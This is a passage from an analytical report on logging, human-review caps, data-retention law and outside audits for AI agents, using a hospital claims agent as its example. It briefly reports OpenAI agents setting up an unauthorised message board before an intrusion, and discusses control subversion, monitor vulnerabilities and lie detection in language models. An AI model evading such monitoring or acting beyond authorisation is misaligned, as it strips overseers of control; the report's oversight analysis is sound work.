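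Staff have the same protection as patients. ICLE reports that the French data-protection regulator fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million for excessive monitoring of employees, and that France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million in December 2025. A hospital that times every approval to spot rushed reviews is also monitoring its employees. It could look at each person's daily total first and examine individual timings only when that total is implausible.

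### The EU Court's rulings on blanket retention

The Court of Justice of the European Union has gone further than the GDPR's general wording in a series of cases about traffic and location data from telephone and internet companies. These data show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court annulled an EU directive that made these companies keep such data for between six months and two years, so that the authorities could use it against serious crime. The directive covered practically everyone, including people with no link to any crime. It set no objective limits on the authorities' access and did not vary the retention period according to how useful the data was. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court held that national laws also could not require general and indiscriminate retention to fight crime, but could require targeted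 retention to fight serious crime.

Later rulings added exceptions. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) allowed general retention for a limited time when a country faces a serious national security threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable. It also allowed a "quick freeze", in which an authority orders companies to preserve data they already hold. A short retention period does not make a blanket rule lawful. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the Court rejected a German law that required only ten weeks' retention for traffic data and four for location data. A second *La Quadrature du Net* judgment, in 2024, allowed general retention of internet addresses to fight crime if companies store them strictly apart from other data, so that nobody can draw precise conclusions about a person's private life.

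None of these rulings directly governs the hospital's log. They concern laws that required companies to keep customers' communications data for the state, whereas the hospital keeps records of its own transactions to account for its decisions. The rulings would matter much more if a legislature ordered every organisation to keep the full content of all agent sessions for years in case the police wanted it. Agents read emails and patient files, so such an archive could reveal more than a list of phone calls. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum is much narrower, because it covers only high-risk systems, does not require full content, and can be overridden by data-protection law. It would probably survive a challenge on these grounds, though the Court has not ruled on one.

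The Court's reasoning is still useful to the hospital. The Court objected above all to indiscriminate retention, so a schedule with different periods for different records is easier to defend than one long period for everything. The 2024 judgment is also a good reason to store the codes that replace patients' names separately from the table that decodes them.

### Drizly and Rite Aid

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices. ICLE compares two FTC orders to show that companies can get into trouble for keeping too much data or for not monitoring enough.

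Drizly, an alcohol-delivery company, suffered a breach that exposed the data of about 2.5 million customers. The FTC's order, announced in 2022, made it destroy data it did not need and limit what it collected in future. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to look for shoplifters and flagged innocent customers. In 2023 the FTC alleged that it had done so without reasonable safeguards, including checks on how often the technology was wrong. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

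The two cases conflict less than pairing them suggests. The FTC also faulted Drizly for failing to monitor its network for intruders, and the excess data Drizly kept was customer data with no business purpose. Rite Aid should have checked whether its matches were right, which requires a sample of outcomes, not a larger archive. A company could satisfy both orders by monitoring its systems closely and retaining little data. Both orders are settlements that bind only their parties (Drizly's covers its chief executive as well as the company), so ICLE overstates the Rite Aid case when it says the action "established" a rule.

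Neither order specifies how long a company may keep a security log that contains personal data, so some doubt remains. The hospital's best protection is a written schedule that gives a reason for each retention period, which the Drizly order required.

### The Telemetry Paradox

Telemetry is data that a running system automatically reports about itself. ICLE thinks cautious companies record too little about their agents because of a problem it calls the "Telemetry Paradox". Securing an agent takes detailed monitoring, but detailed monitoring collects more regulated data, and the company can't tell in advance which designs a regulator will accept. A company that records too much can be sued over a specific violation, whereas the losses from recording too little are spread out and hard to trace to the missing log.

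One of ICLE's two examples is a hospital claims agent. The hospital needs tool-call logs and reasoning traces to detect planted instructions and unusual bills, but these records can contain health information protected by HIPAA, which limits many uses of that information to the minimum necessary. The other example is a software supplier whose agent works for many customers. The supplier has to compare sessions to notice an intruder moving between accounts, but each customer's contract may set a different deletion date for the same stream of logs.

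Legal doubt could plausibly lead companies to log less about their agents, but the evidence for this comes from other settings. ICLE cites a study by Bloom, Bond and Van Reenen in which higher uncertainty roughly halved the response of firms' first-year investment to changes in demand. It also cites an analysis of 27 Singapore enforcement cases in which logging and monitoring were among the security controls that companies most often failed. Neither shows that legal doubt has reduced logging of agents, and the Singapore companies may simply have neglected their logs. US agencies that missed their logging deadlines mostly blamed storage and money.

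ICLE wants NIST to define which telemetry is necessary for security, and to publish profiles specifying which retention periods are justified in fields such as healthcare. It does not ask for a numerical cap, but such a definition could work as a cap if regulators agreed not to pursue companies that stayed within it.

ICLE also offers a test for identifying legal limits on data that add cost without protecting privacy. The data must serve mainly to detect or trace breaches, be less intrusive than content, and record events that reveal little about anyone, as an error code does. Access must also be controlled, retention limited and secondary uses barred. The hospital's structured records come fairly close, although account numbers are more revealing than error codes. Reasoning traces fail the test because they repeat what the agent read in the patient's file. So the test would not free the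 hospital to keep some of the records it needs in ICLE's example.

### Whether spending should stop at 37% of expected loss

ICLE supports its case with a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. People often quote the model's main result as a rule that a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on security, which appears to provide a cap.

The figure comes from a simple trade-off. Let *E* be the expected loss if the firm spends nothing, meaning the chance of a breach multiplied by its cost. In one version of the model, every extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. After the firm has spent *z*, the expected loss is *E*e^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how well the spending works. The firm wants to minimise the sum of its remaining loss and its spending:

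total cost = E·e^(−kz) + z

Setting the derivative to zero gives *z* = ln(*kE*)/*k*. As a share of the expected loss, the best spending is:

z / E = ln(kE) / (kE)

This share peaks at 1/e, or 36.8%, when *kE* equals e, or about 2.718. If *kE* is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing.

The table applies the formula to a hospital with an expected loss of $1 million a year. To test ICLE's claim that modest legal ambiguity can eliminate a substantial share of worthwhile monitoring, the last column assumes that legal doubt makes all monitoring 20% more expensive.

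| Cost of halving the remaining risk | Best spending | Expected loss that remains | Monitoring lost if it costs 20% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $190,000 | $72,000 | 7% |
| $255,000 | $368,000 | $368,000 | 18% |
| $500,000 | $236,000 | $721,000 | 56% |
| $700,000 | Nothing | $1,000,000 | None to lose |

In this model, 37% is the most that is worth spending, and the right amount is often much less. ICLE's claim holds where monitoring works poorly for its price. Where monitoring works well, the hospital should buy nearly as much of it as it would without the legal doubt. The 37% limit doesn't settle whether ICLE's claim holds, because it doesn't show how strongly spending responds to cost.

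The model also assumes diminishing returns, where the first dollar does more good than the next, and this fits some of the hospital's risks badly. An approval checkpoint that covers only half the payment routes may be worth very little if an attacker can use the other half. If a complete checkpoint cost $600,000 a year and removed nearly all of a $1 million expected loss, the hospital should buy it, even though it would cost 60% of the expected loss.

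The firm in the model is also risk-neutral and knows its expected loss. Suppose a leak of the whole patient database would cost $500 million. If the chance of a leak is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is $500,000 and the 37% limit is $184,000. If the chance is 1 in 100, the limit is $1.84 million. A hospital that has never had such a leak can't tell which probability is right. It also wouldn't be indifferent between a certain bill for $500,000 and a small chance of a bill that would bankrupt it. Gordon and Loeb left catastrophic losses outside their model.

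Finally, the original model counts only the firm's own losses, while a wrong refund or a leaked file also hurts patients and insurers. ICLE cites a 2015 extension by Gordon and colleagues, in which harm to others raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of that harm. If the hospital's own expected loss is $1 million and everyone else's is $9 million, the upper limit on spending becomes about $3.7 million. The hospital would not spend that much to avoid a $1 million loss without a legal duty or a liability rule. The 37% rule is a reasonable check on spending to prevent frequent, modest errors whose losses fall on the hospital, but a poor reason to cap what a regulator may require against rare disasters or harm to outsiders.

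### What a review cap costs

The effect of a cap on human review is easier to calculate. Suppose the hospital caps review at 100 randomly chosen high-risk actions a day, 0.1% of all high-risk actions are faulty, and reviewers recognise every fault they see. On a given day, they have a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, chance of finding at least one fault. By the sampling formula used earlier, a 95% chance requires about 3,000 reviews, which take 30 days. The agent performs 2,000 high-risk actions a day, two of them faulty on average, so it will have performed about 60 faulty actions by then.

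| Reviews per day | Reviewers' time per day | Daily chance of meeting a fault | Days to reach 95% | Faulty actions by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 hours | 4.9% | 60 | 120 |
| 100 | 8 hours | 9.5% | 30 | 60 |
| 300 | 25 hours | 25.9% | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 83 hours | 63.2% | 3 | 6 |

A cap therefore lowers the cost of review but delays detection, and the hospital can estimate whether the savings justify the delay. Over 30 days, reviewing all 2,000 actions a day would take 5,000 hours, compared with 250 under the cap of 100. If reviewers cost $40 an hour, the cap saves $190,000 but leaves about 57 of the 60 faulty actions unreviewed. The cap is worth having if each of those costs less than about $3,300 on average, which might be true of mistakes in small refunds but not of $12,000 payments to the wrong account.

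An average doesn't help with the 300 actions a day that the hospital can't undo. If a cap of 100 covered those too, at least 200 would take effect every day without approval. The cap should apply only to the 1,700 reversible actions.

A fixed number of daily reviews also allows more faults before detection as the agent's workload grows. If the workload doubled, 100 reviews a day would still take 30 days to reach a 95% chance of catching at least one fault, but the agent would have made 120 faulty actions instead of 60. The hospital should first decide how many faults it can tolerate before somebody notices one, then calculate how many reviews that requires.

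### Caps that lift after an incident

A conditional cap applies until a specified event lifts it. One such event is an incident, such as a confirmed payment to the wrong account. Another is an unexplained anomaly, such as a transfer that appears on the bank's statement but not in the agent's log. A change of model should also lift the cap, because 3,000 clean reviews of the old model are weak evidence about the new one. The same applies to a new tool or approval rule.

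Suppose a trigger raises the hospital's sample from 100 reviews a day to 600 for five days. The hospital then completes 3,000 reviews, and so reaches 95%, in five days instead of 30. Each trigger adds about 208 hours of work. During those days, reviewing takes 50 hours a day instead of eight, so the hospital can complete the extra reviews only if it can borrow about five more trained people at short notice.

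*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a US bill that would regulate developers of the largest AI models, contains a similar arrangement. The biggest developers would undergo regular assessments by a licensed outside organisation, and a Commerce Department official could order an extra one at any time, including after a critical safety incident or a substantial modification. If new information, emergent model capabilities or material changes to a model invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the assessor would have seven days to report it. Including emergent capabilities is useful because it covers changes that nobody planned.

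Whoever lifts a cap also needs a way to restore it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the same bill lets the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The hospital could likewise return to 100 reviews after five days unless somebody gave a written reason to continue, because managers would soon hesitate to start extra review if it had no end date.

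A conditional cap works only if someone recognises the trigger for lifting it. OpenAI's staff saw its agents' unauthorised message board weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion and let the evaluation continue. A rule that lifts the cap after "serious anomalies" would have left the decision to the same people. The hospital should use triggers that software can detect, such as an unmatched transfer or a new version number, and that nobody on the billing team can cancel. An agent that overpays every refund by $3 may still never set off a trigger, so the ordinary random sampling has to continue.

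Caps on recording are harder to make conditional, because lifting one today does not recover last week's content. The hospital could partly solve this with a short buffer, holding the full content of all calls for seven days, about 140 GB, and deleting it on schedule unless a trigger freezes it. This resembles the quick freeze that the EU Court accepted, although the hospital would still have to justify keeping a week of copied patient files and restrict who can open them. The buffer would help the hospital investigate an unmatched transfer found by the nightly comparison, but not a complaint that a patient makes in month nine, because any content that wasn't frozen would have been deleted.

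### Federal ceilings on state law

A cap can also limit lawmakers. In the United States, Congress can pre-empt state law, meaning a federal statute displaces it. The federal rule can be a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which does not.

Supporters of a ceiling want companies to follow one set of rules. Scott Peters, a Democratic congressman who backs the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that he prefers uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that federal pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, based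 on CCIA's own assumptions about faster AI adoption, so the estimate is poor evidence of what companies spend complying with different state rules.

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, made a better argument at a December panel (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He pointed to online-safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect or keep to do it. Logging rules could clash in the same way. If one state required four years of agent records and another required deletion after two, a hospital group operating in both would need two systems.

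Opponents worry that a weak federal rule would stop states from passing stronger ones. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released an early draft of a bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, as saying the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". In a letter, 203 state lawmakers opposed the freeze. One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

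The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a narrower cap on state requirements and does not mention a three-year limit. Section 9 would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still regulate the organisations and people that use AI, protect minors, set their own procurement rules and enforce generally applicable laws.

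The hospital uses an agent but did not develop the model behind it, so under this version a state could still require it to log refunds or have a person approve them. The ceiling would affect what a state could learn from the model's developer. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill Fiefia proposed in Utah that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. The bill died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it. Section 9 would bar its core provisions if Utah tried again to pass them.

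On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would set minimum requirements instead of a cap, so more protective state laws would survive, but she had not released the full text by 29 November, Broadband Breakfast reported. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

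The original bill has not become law. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action since the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on the same day. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. Of the three speakers on the December panel, Fiefia and Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), did not expect a comprehensive law within a year.

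The Trump administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without an act of Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a proposed statement that a federal regulatory scheme pre-empts laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with it. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

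The same article raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". This is especially hard to decide for logs, because both longer and shorter retention can protect people. If a federal law required one year of retention, one state could require five years to protect people who discover harm late, while another could require deletion after six months to protect privacy. Congress could avoid much of this dispute by setting a minimum retention period for structured records and letting states set maximum periods for full content.

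## When an outside audit can replace direct inspection

An insurer that pays the hospital's claims could ask to read the agent's records itself. The hospital would rather commission one audit and send every insurer the report, because the records contain patients' files and each inspection takes staff time. Whether an insurer should accept the report depends on what it would have gained from reading the records.

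### What inspection achieves

An inspector can check a claim, such as the hospital's statement that a person approved every refund above $10,000. While looking for approvals, she might also notice a problem nobody thought to ask about, such as the agent emailing patient summaries to an address outside the hospital. Inspection also acts as a deterrent, because staff who can't predict which records she will open have a reason to keep all of them in order. If the agent has harmed someone, she can secure the original records as evidence.

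A substitute may do one of these jobs well and the others badly, so the insurer should first decide which it needs done. It should then consider who might be deceiving whom. A clerk might hide a mistake from the hospital, the hospital might hide one from the insurer, and the agent's supplier might hide a defect from both. A check that would catch the clerk could be useless against managers who control every record the auditor sees, so the insurer also needs to know what the auditor had access to. A report based on interviews is weaker than one based on statements from the bank, even if the auditor words it firmly.

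Finally, the insurer should ask whether it could still inspect the records itself if the audit proved unreliable. If the hospital deletes full content after 12 months and the insurer learns in month 14 that the auditor was careless, much of what it wanted to read will be gone. An audit is a safer substitute when the hospital keeps the records after the audit and the contract lets the insurer request them.

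### Audit reports and certificates

SOC 2, an accountants' format for reporting on an organisation's controls, is common among software suppliers and has two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

Suppose the hospital's approval server fails for three weeks in March, and the harness lets every refund through in the meantime. A design report dated January would still be accurate, but it wouldn't reveal the failure. If refunds are spread evenly over the year, an auditor who checks 40 of the year's refunds at random has about a 91% chance of picking at least one from those three weeks (1 − (49/52)⁴⁰). Zhao makes a similar point with the email agent. Its configuration included an approval step but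 did not show whether people had approved March's emails, because it contained no record of any email.

A period report based on a sample of 40 would almost certainly miss a single unapproved refund. The insurer should check that the auditor drew her sample from the bank's statement, since the agent's log may be incomplete.

Certification of a management system is further removed from the records. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to have policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. A certifier checks that the organisation has these and uses them, but gives no opinion on any particular refund. The hospital could reasonably use certificates to shorten a list of suppliers, but an insurer that wants to know whether anyone approved last year's refunds needs a period report.

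### Liability and insurance

Another approach is to inspect nothing and make the hospital pay for the harm its agent causes. This deters carelessness, even about faults an auditor would not think to look for. But victims can win compensation only if they can trace the harm to the hospital. Suppose the agent causes $1 million of harm a year and victims can prove the hospital's responsibility for a quarter of it (both figures are illustrative). The hospital then expects to pay $250,000 and has too little reason to prevent the rest. Much of the proof is in the hospital's own log, so liability works best where somebody can inspect that log afterwards.

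An insurer that covers the hospital against such claims has its own reasons to ask about controls, and may charge less if they are good. But it cares mainly about losses it might have to pay, which stop at the policy's limit, and the policy may exclude AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions, and require AI developers that sell to government to have explicit cover for AI risks. Insurance therefore adds a useful second check on the hospital, but a payout after an injury doesn't show what the agent did.

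### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. They designed it for developers of the most advanced models, but its main idea, that an auditor with less access has to take more on trust, applies to a hospital too. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and each adds to the access the auditor had at the level before.

| Level | What auditors can see | What they assume about honesty | What they can detect | What they can miss |
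|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Outputs, reasoning traces and raw scores from several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; key staff | The company's statements are largely true | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
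| AAL-2, moderate | Some internals of key systems; samples of training and test logs; computing, decision and incident records; some training data; staff from several departments | The areas sampled are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
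| AAL-3, high | All internals of all models; training data; detailed logs; any process or decision; all relevant staff and internal messages | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Very sophisticated deception using compromised monitoring or collusion; compromised hardware supply chains |
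| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; model weights and deployment settings; buildings and staff at short notice | The company may cheat aggressively and have ample resources to do it | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs and systems running without safeguards | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in long-studied cryptography |

An AAL-1 audit usually takes a few weeks and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. AAL-2 takes months and might cost $1 million or more, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. The paper describes these figures as very uncertain, and an audit of one hospital agent should cost far less. In January 2026 the paper recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It did not consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible yet, so the entries for those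 levels are predictions. Many of its authors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI and would benefit from more demand for that work.

At the hospital, an auditor working at something like AAL-2 would compare a sample of refunds on the bank's statement with the approval records. She would probably catch a supervisor who had stopped approving refunds. But she could easily miss a second bank account that managers had opened for the agent and left out of the documents.

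### How much access an auditor needs

Companies often resist showing auditors the inside of a model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether an auditor could make up for limited access with more test queries or more computing power. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. At first the probe could see only the model's answers. They then added the raw scores behind the answers, followed by the model's internal layers one at a time. They also varied the number of queries and the size of the probe, ran each combination 64 times, and mapped which combinations gave equally good results. If a probe with less access and more queries did as well as one with more access, queries could replace access for that task.

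In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with known gaps for this task. With the larger probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the answers, so an auditor can estimate it by collecting enough of them.

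The second task involved a dishonest developer, who answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Probes given only the answers scored about 0.50 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of honest and manipulated answers. Neither more queries nor larger probes helped. Access to the model's raw scores raised the average by 0.08, the last internal layer added 0.06, and the first internal layer added another 0.05.

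The third task was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access scored 0.90 on average, slightly below the 0.92 for probes with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer. Probes with both 3,000 transcripts and one layer averaged 0.98, and further layers added little. But when the researchers tested the best-equipped probes on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, more access made the results worse.

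Broad access is therefore not always worth the effort of getting it. To find out whether the claims agent bills one group of patients more than another, an auditor mainly needs a lot of bills. If she suspects someone is showing her false bills, she needs evidence that the hospital can't easily fake, because more bills from the same source won't help. For refunds, the bank's statement is such evidence, and it is much easier to read than a model's internal layers.

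The numbers don't transfer to a hospital, because the models in the first two tasks were tiny, the lies came from a benchmark, and better auditing methods might learn more from the same access. The fall to 0.67 is a good reason not to accept "our lie detector found nothing" as proof that an agent is honest.

### A trial of an assurance process

An outside assessor can also look at how people chose, built and use a system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a process for this. An assessor interviews people in every role, from leaders to those the system affects, collects data, code and documents, and rates each stage of the system's life on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The assessor then gives the whole system one of four grades. One grade is reserved for cases where the assessor had too little access to judge,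 so a company cannot get a clean report by refusing to cooperate.

The researchers tried the process on two real systems. The first was a document-labelling tool that a large private firm had already retired. The second, still in testing, helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. Interviews with 11 people revealed problems that testing the software alone would probably have missed. The document tool existed partly because managers wanted to be seen doing something with AI, and one of its designers said the team had built "something that no one was asking for". An employee who used the housing tool could not get concrete information on its effects.

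Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance also reviewed the process and generally found it sound and usable, but one of them could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for it.

These results are encouraging, but they mostly support using an assessor to find problems nobody had asked about. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance records or documentation, so they didn't test whether the process can check what people say against the records. Neither system was an agent that could move money. The researchers also applied their own framework and recruited the experts partly through their own contacts. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsors a centre that helped fund the work.

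### Audit laws and the White House accord

Illinois has gone furthest towards requiring outside audits of advanced AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work as intended.

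The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require her to read them on its premises and forbid her to take notes or keep copies. In her report, she must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

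The main weakness is that the auditor checks only whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, which centre on publishing a safety framework and following it. A developer could pass by faithfully following a modest framework. The Act also only partly ensures that direct inspection can be restored later. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a model is in use plus five years, but the audit provisions don't require it to keep everything the auditor read. The Act doesn't cover the hospital, so an insurer can't infer from a clean audit of the model's developer that anyone approved the hospital's refunds.

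In July 2026 the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the Act as the only U.S. AI law that requires third-party audits, although New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023.

California's lawmakers have considered two other designs. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the state's attorney general certify AI developers, and given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. An auditor's access would have depended largely on the rules each body wrote. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, so it dealt more with who the auditors were than with what they could see. The defence in SB 813 is risky because certification would weaken lawsuits, which are another substitute for direct inspection. If a careless certifier passed a dangerous system, victims might find it harder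 to sue.

Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes its commitment under the accord as agreeing to independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is not legally enforceable, so it gives an auditor no right to demand a particular record.

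### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access "comparable to an employee's", as ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has pledged to match it. An evaluator who works among the staff for months can see decisions as people make them, and is more likely than a visiting auditor to notice something unexpected.

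The agreements vary a lot. The table draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* for Anthropic. For OpenAI, it draws on ITPro and on Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
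| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them | Relevant code, training data, some training records and intermediate versions of models | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI; staff OpenAI has selected |
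| METR at OpenAI | Dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, and whether its systems would recognise it | OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The scope of the second part was still under discussion in November |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough | Those internal tests | Six weeks on site |

A fourth organisation at OpenAI, Goodfire, studies the inside of models during training. It will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to a consultant than an auditor.

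METR's six staff at Anthropic have the broadest access. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and METR can publicly challenge any redaction without revealing what was removed. This still falls short of AAL-3, which requires access to all models' internals and the authority to examine anything. OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months, with access rules for each part of the work. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable, according to Infobae.

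Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The programme's terms support his argument. OpenAI's announcement, quoted by ITPro, offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", and OpenAI chooses which staff they may question, a restriction employees would not normally face.

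METR lists outside reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, published on 20 October and 5 November. It also reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An auditor checking a list of documents would probably not have found them. The four agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are too recent to judge by results.

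The hospital will never be able to inspect a model developer, so these evaluators' findings may be the best evidence it can get about the model. Their presence also gives the developer's staff a reason to be careful. But they can't see customer data at Anthropic, so they have little basis for explaining what the hospital's agent did with a particular claim.

### Payment, scope and age

A company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Illinois bars developers from making payment depend on the audit's result, and bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other. These rules remove the most direct incentive to be lenient, but auditors still depend on the developer to hire them again.

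More than 100 AI researchers proposed stricter minimum terms in a public letter on 18 September, including that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic announced the same day that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. Accenture seems unlikely to meet the letter's standard because it already had a large commercial partnership with Anthropic, which Anthropic (2025) said would include training about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Anthropic says that funding for evaluations should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

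METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, although critics have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Its published work is some evidence of independence. When METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research and development, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. A reviewer controlled by Anthropic would probably not have published this criticism, although later reviews may be less frank. The hospital's insurers could avoid much of the problem by sharing the cost of an audit and choosing the auditor themselves.

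An auditor may also answer an easy question instead of the important one. Apollo responds to this problem by publishing the limits of its work, a right it negotiated with OpenAI. This keeps readers from assuming too much, but they still won't know what is in the areas Apollo couldn't examine. A stronger remedy is to let the auditor follow unexpected leads, and METR has some of that freedom in its first assessment at OpenAI. A hospital could set aside a fifth of the auditor's hours for questions she chooses after seeing the records.

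Findings go out of date, too. If an auditor reports on 2025 and an insurer reads the report in November 2026, the evidence is between 10 and 22 months old, and the hospital may have changed its model twice. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw the finding automatically when one of those conditions fails. Any change at the hospital that lifts a cap on reviews should also suspend reliance on the old report until someone has tested the change.

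### Three decisions for the hospital

In an ordinary year, the insurer wants to know whether people approved the large refunds, and has no reason to think that the hospital's managers are lying. It should accept an audit report in place of its own inspection if the report covers the whole year, the auditor drew her sample from the bank's statement, and she reports how many exceptions she found. A certificate, or a report only on the design of the controls, would not be enough. The contract should let the insurer read the records itself if the exceptions exceed an agreed number, and the hospital should keep the records long enough for the insurer to do so.

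Now suppose the insurer notices 60 claims from one weekend with the same unlikely billing code. Last year's report can't explain them, because it covers other claims and the auditor was investigating something else. Someone from outside has to read the records of those claims and of any edit to the code table. An auditor could do this for the insurer, which would keep patients' files away from the insurer's staff. But the insurer should choose the auditor and write the questions, and the auditor must be free to open sessions beyond the 60 if the evidence points to them.

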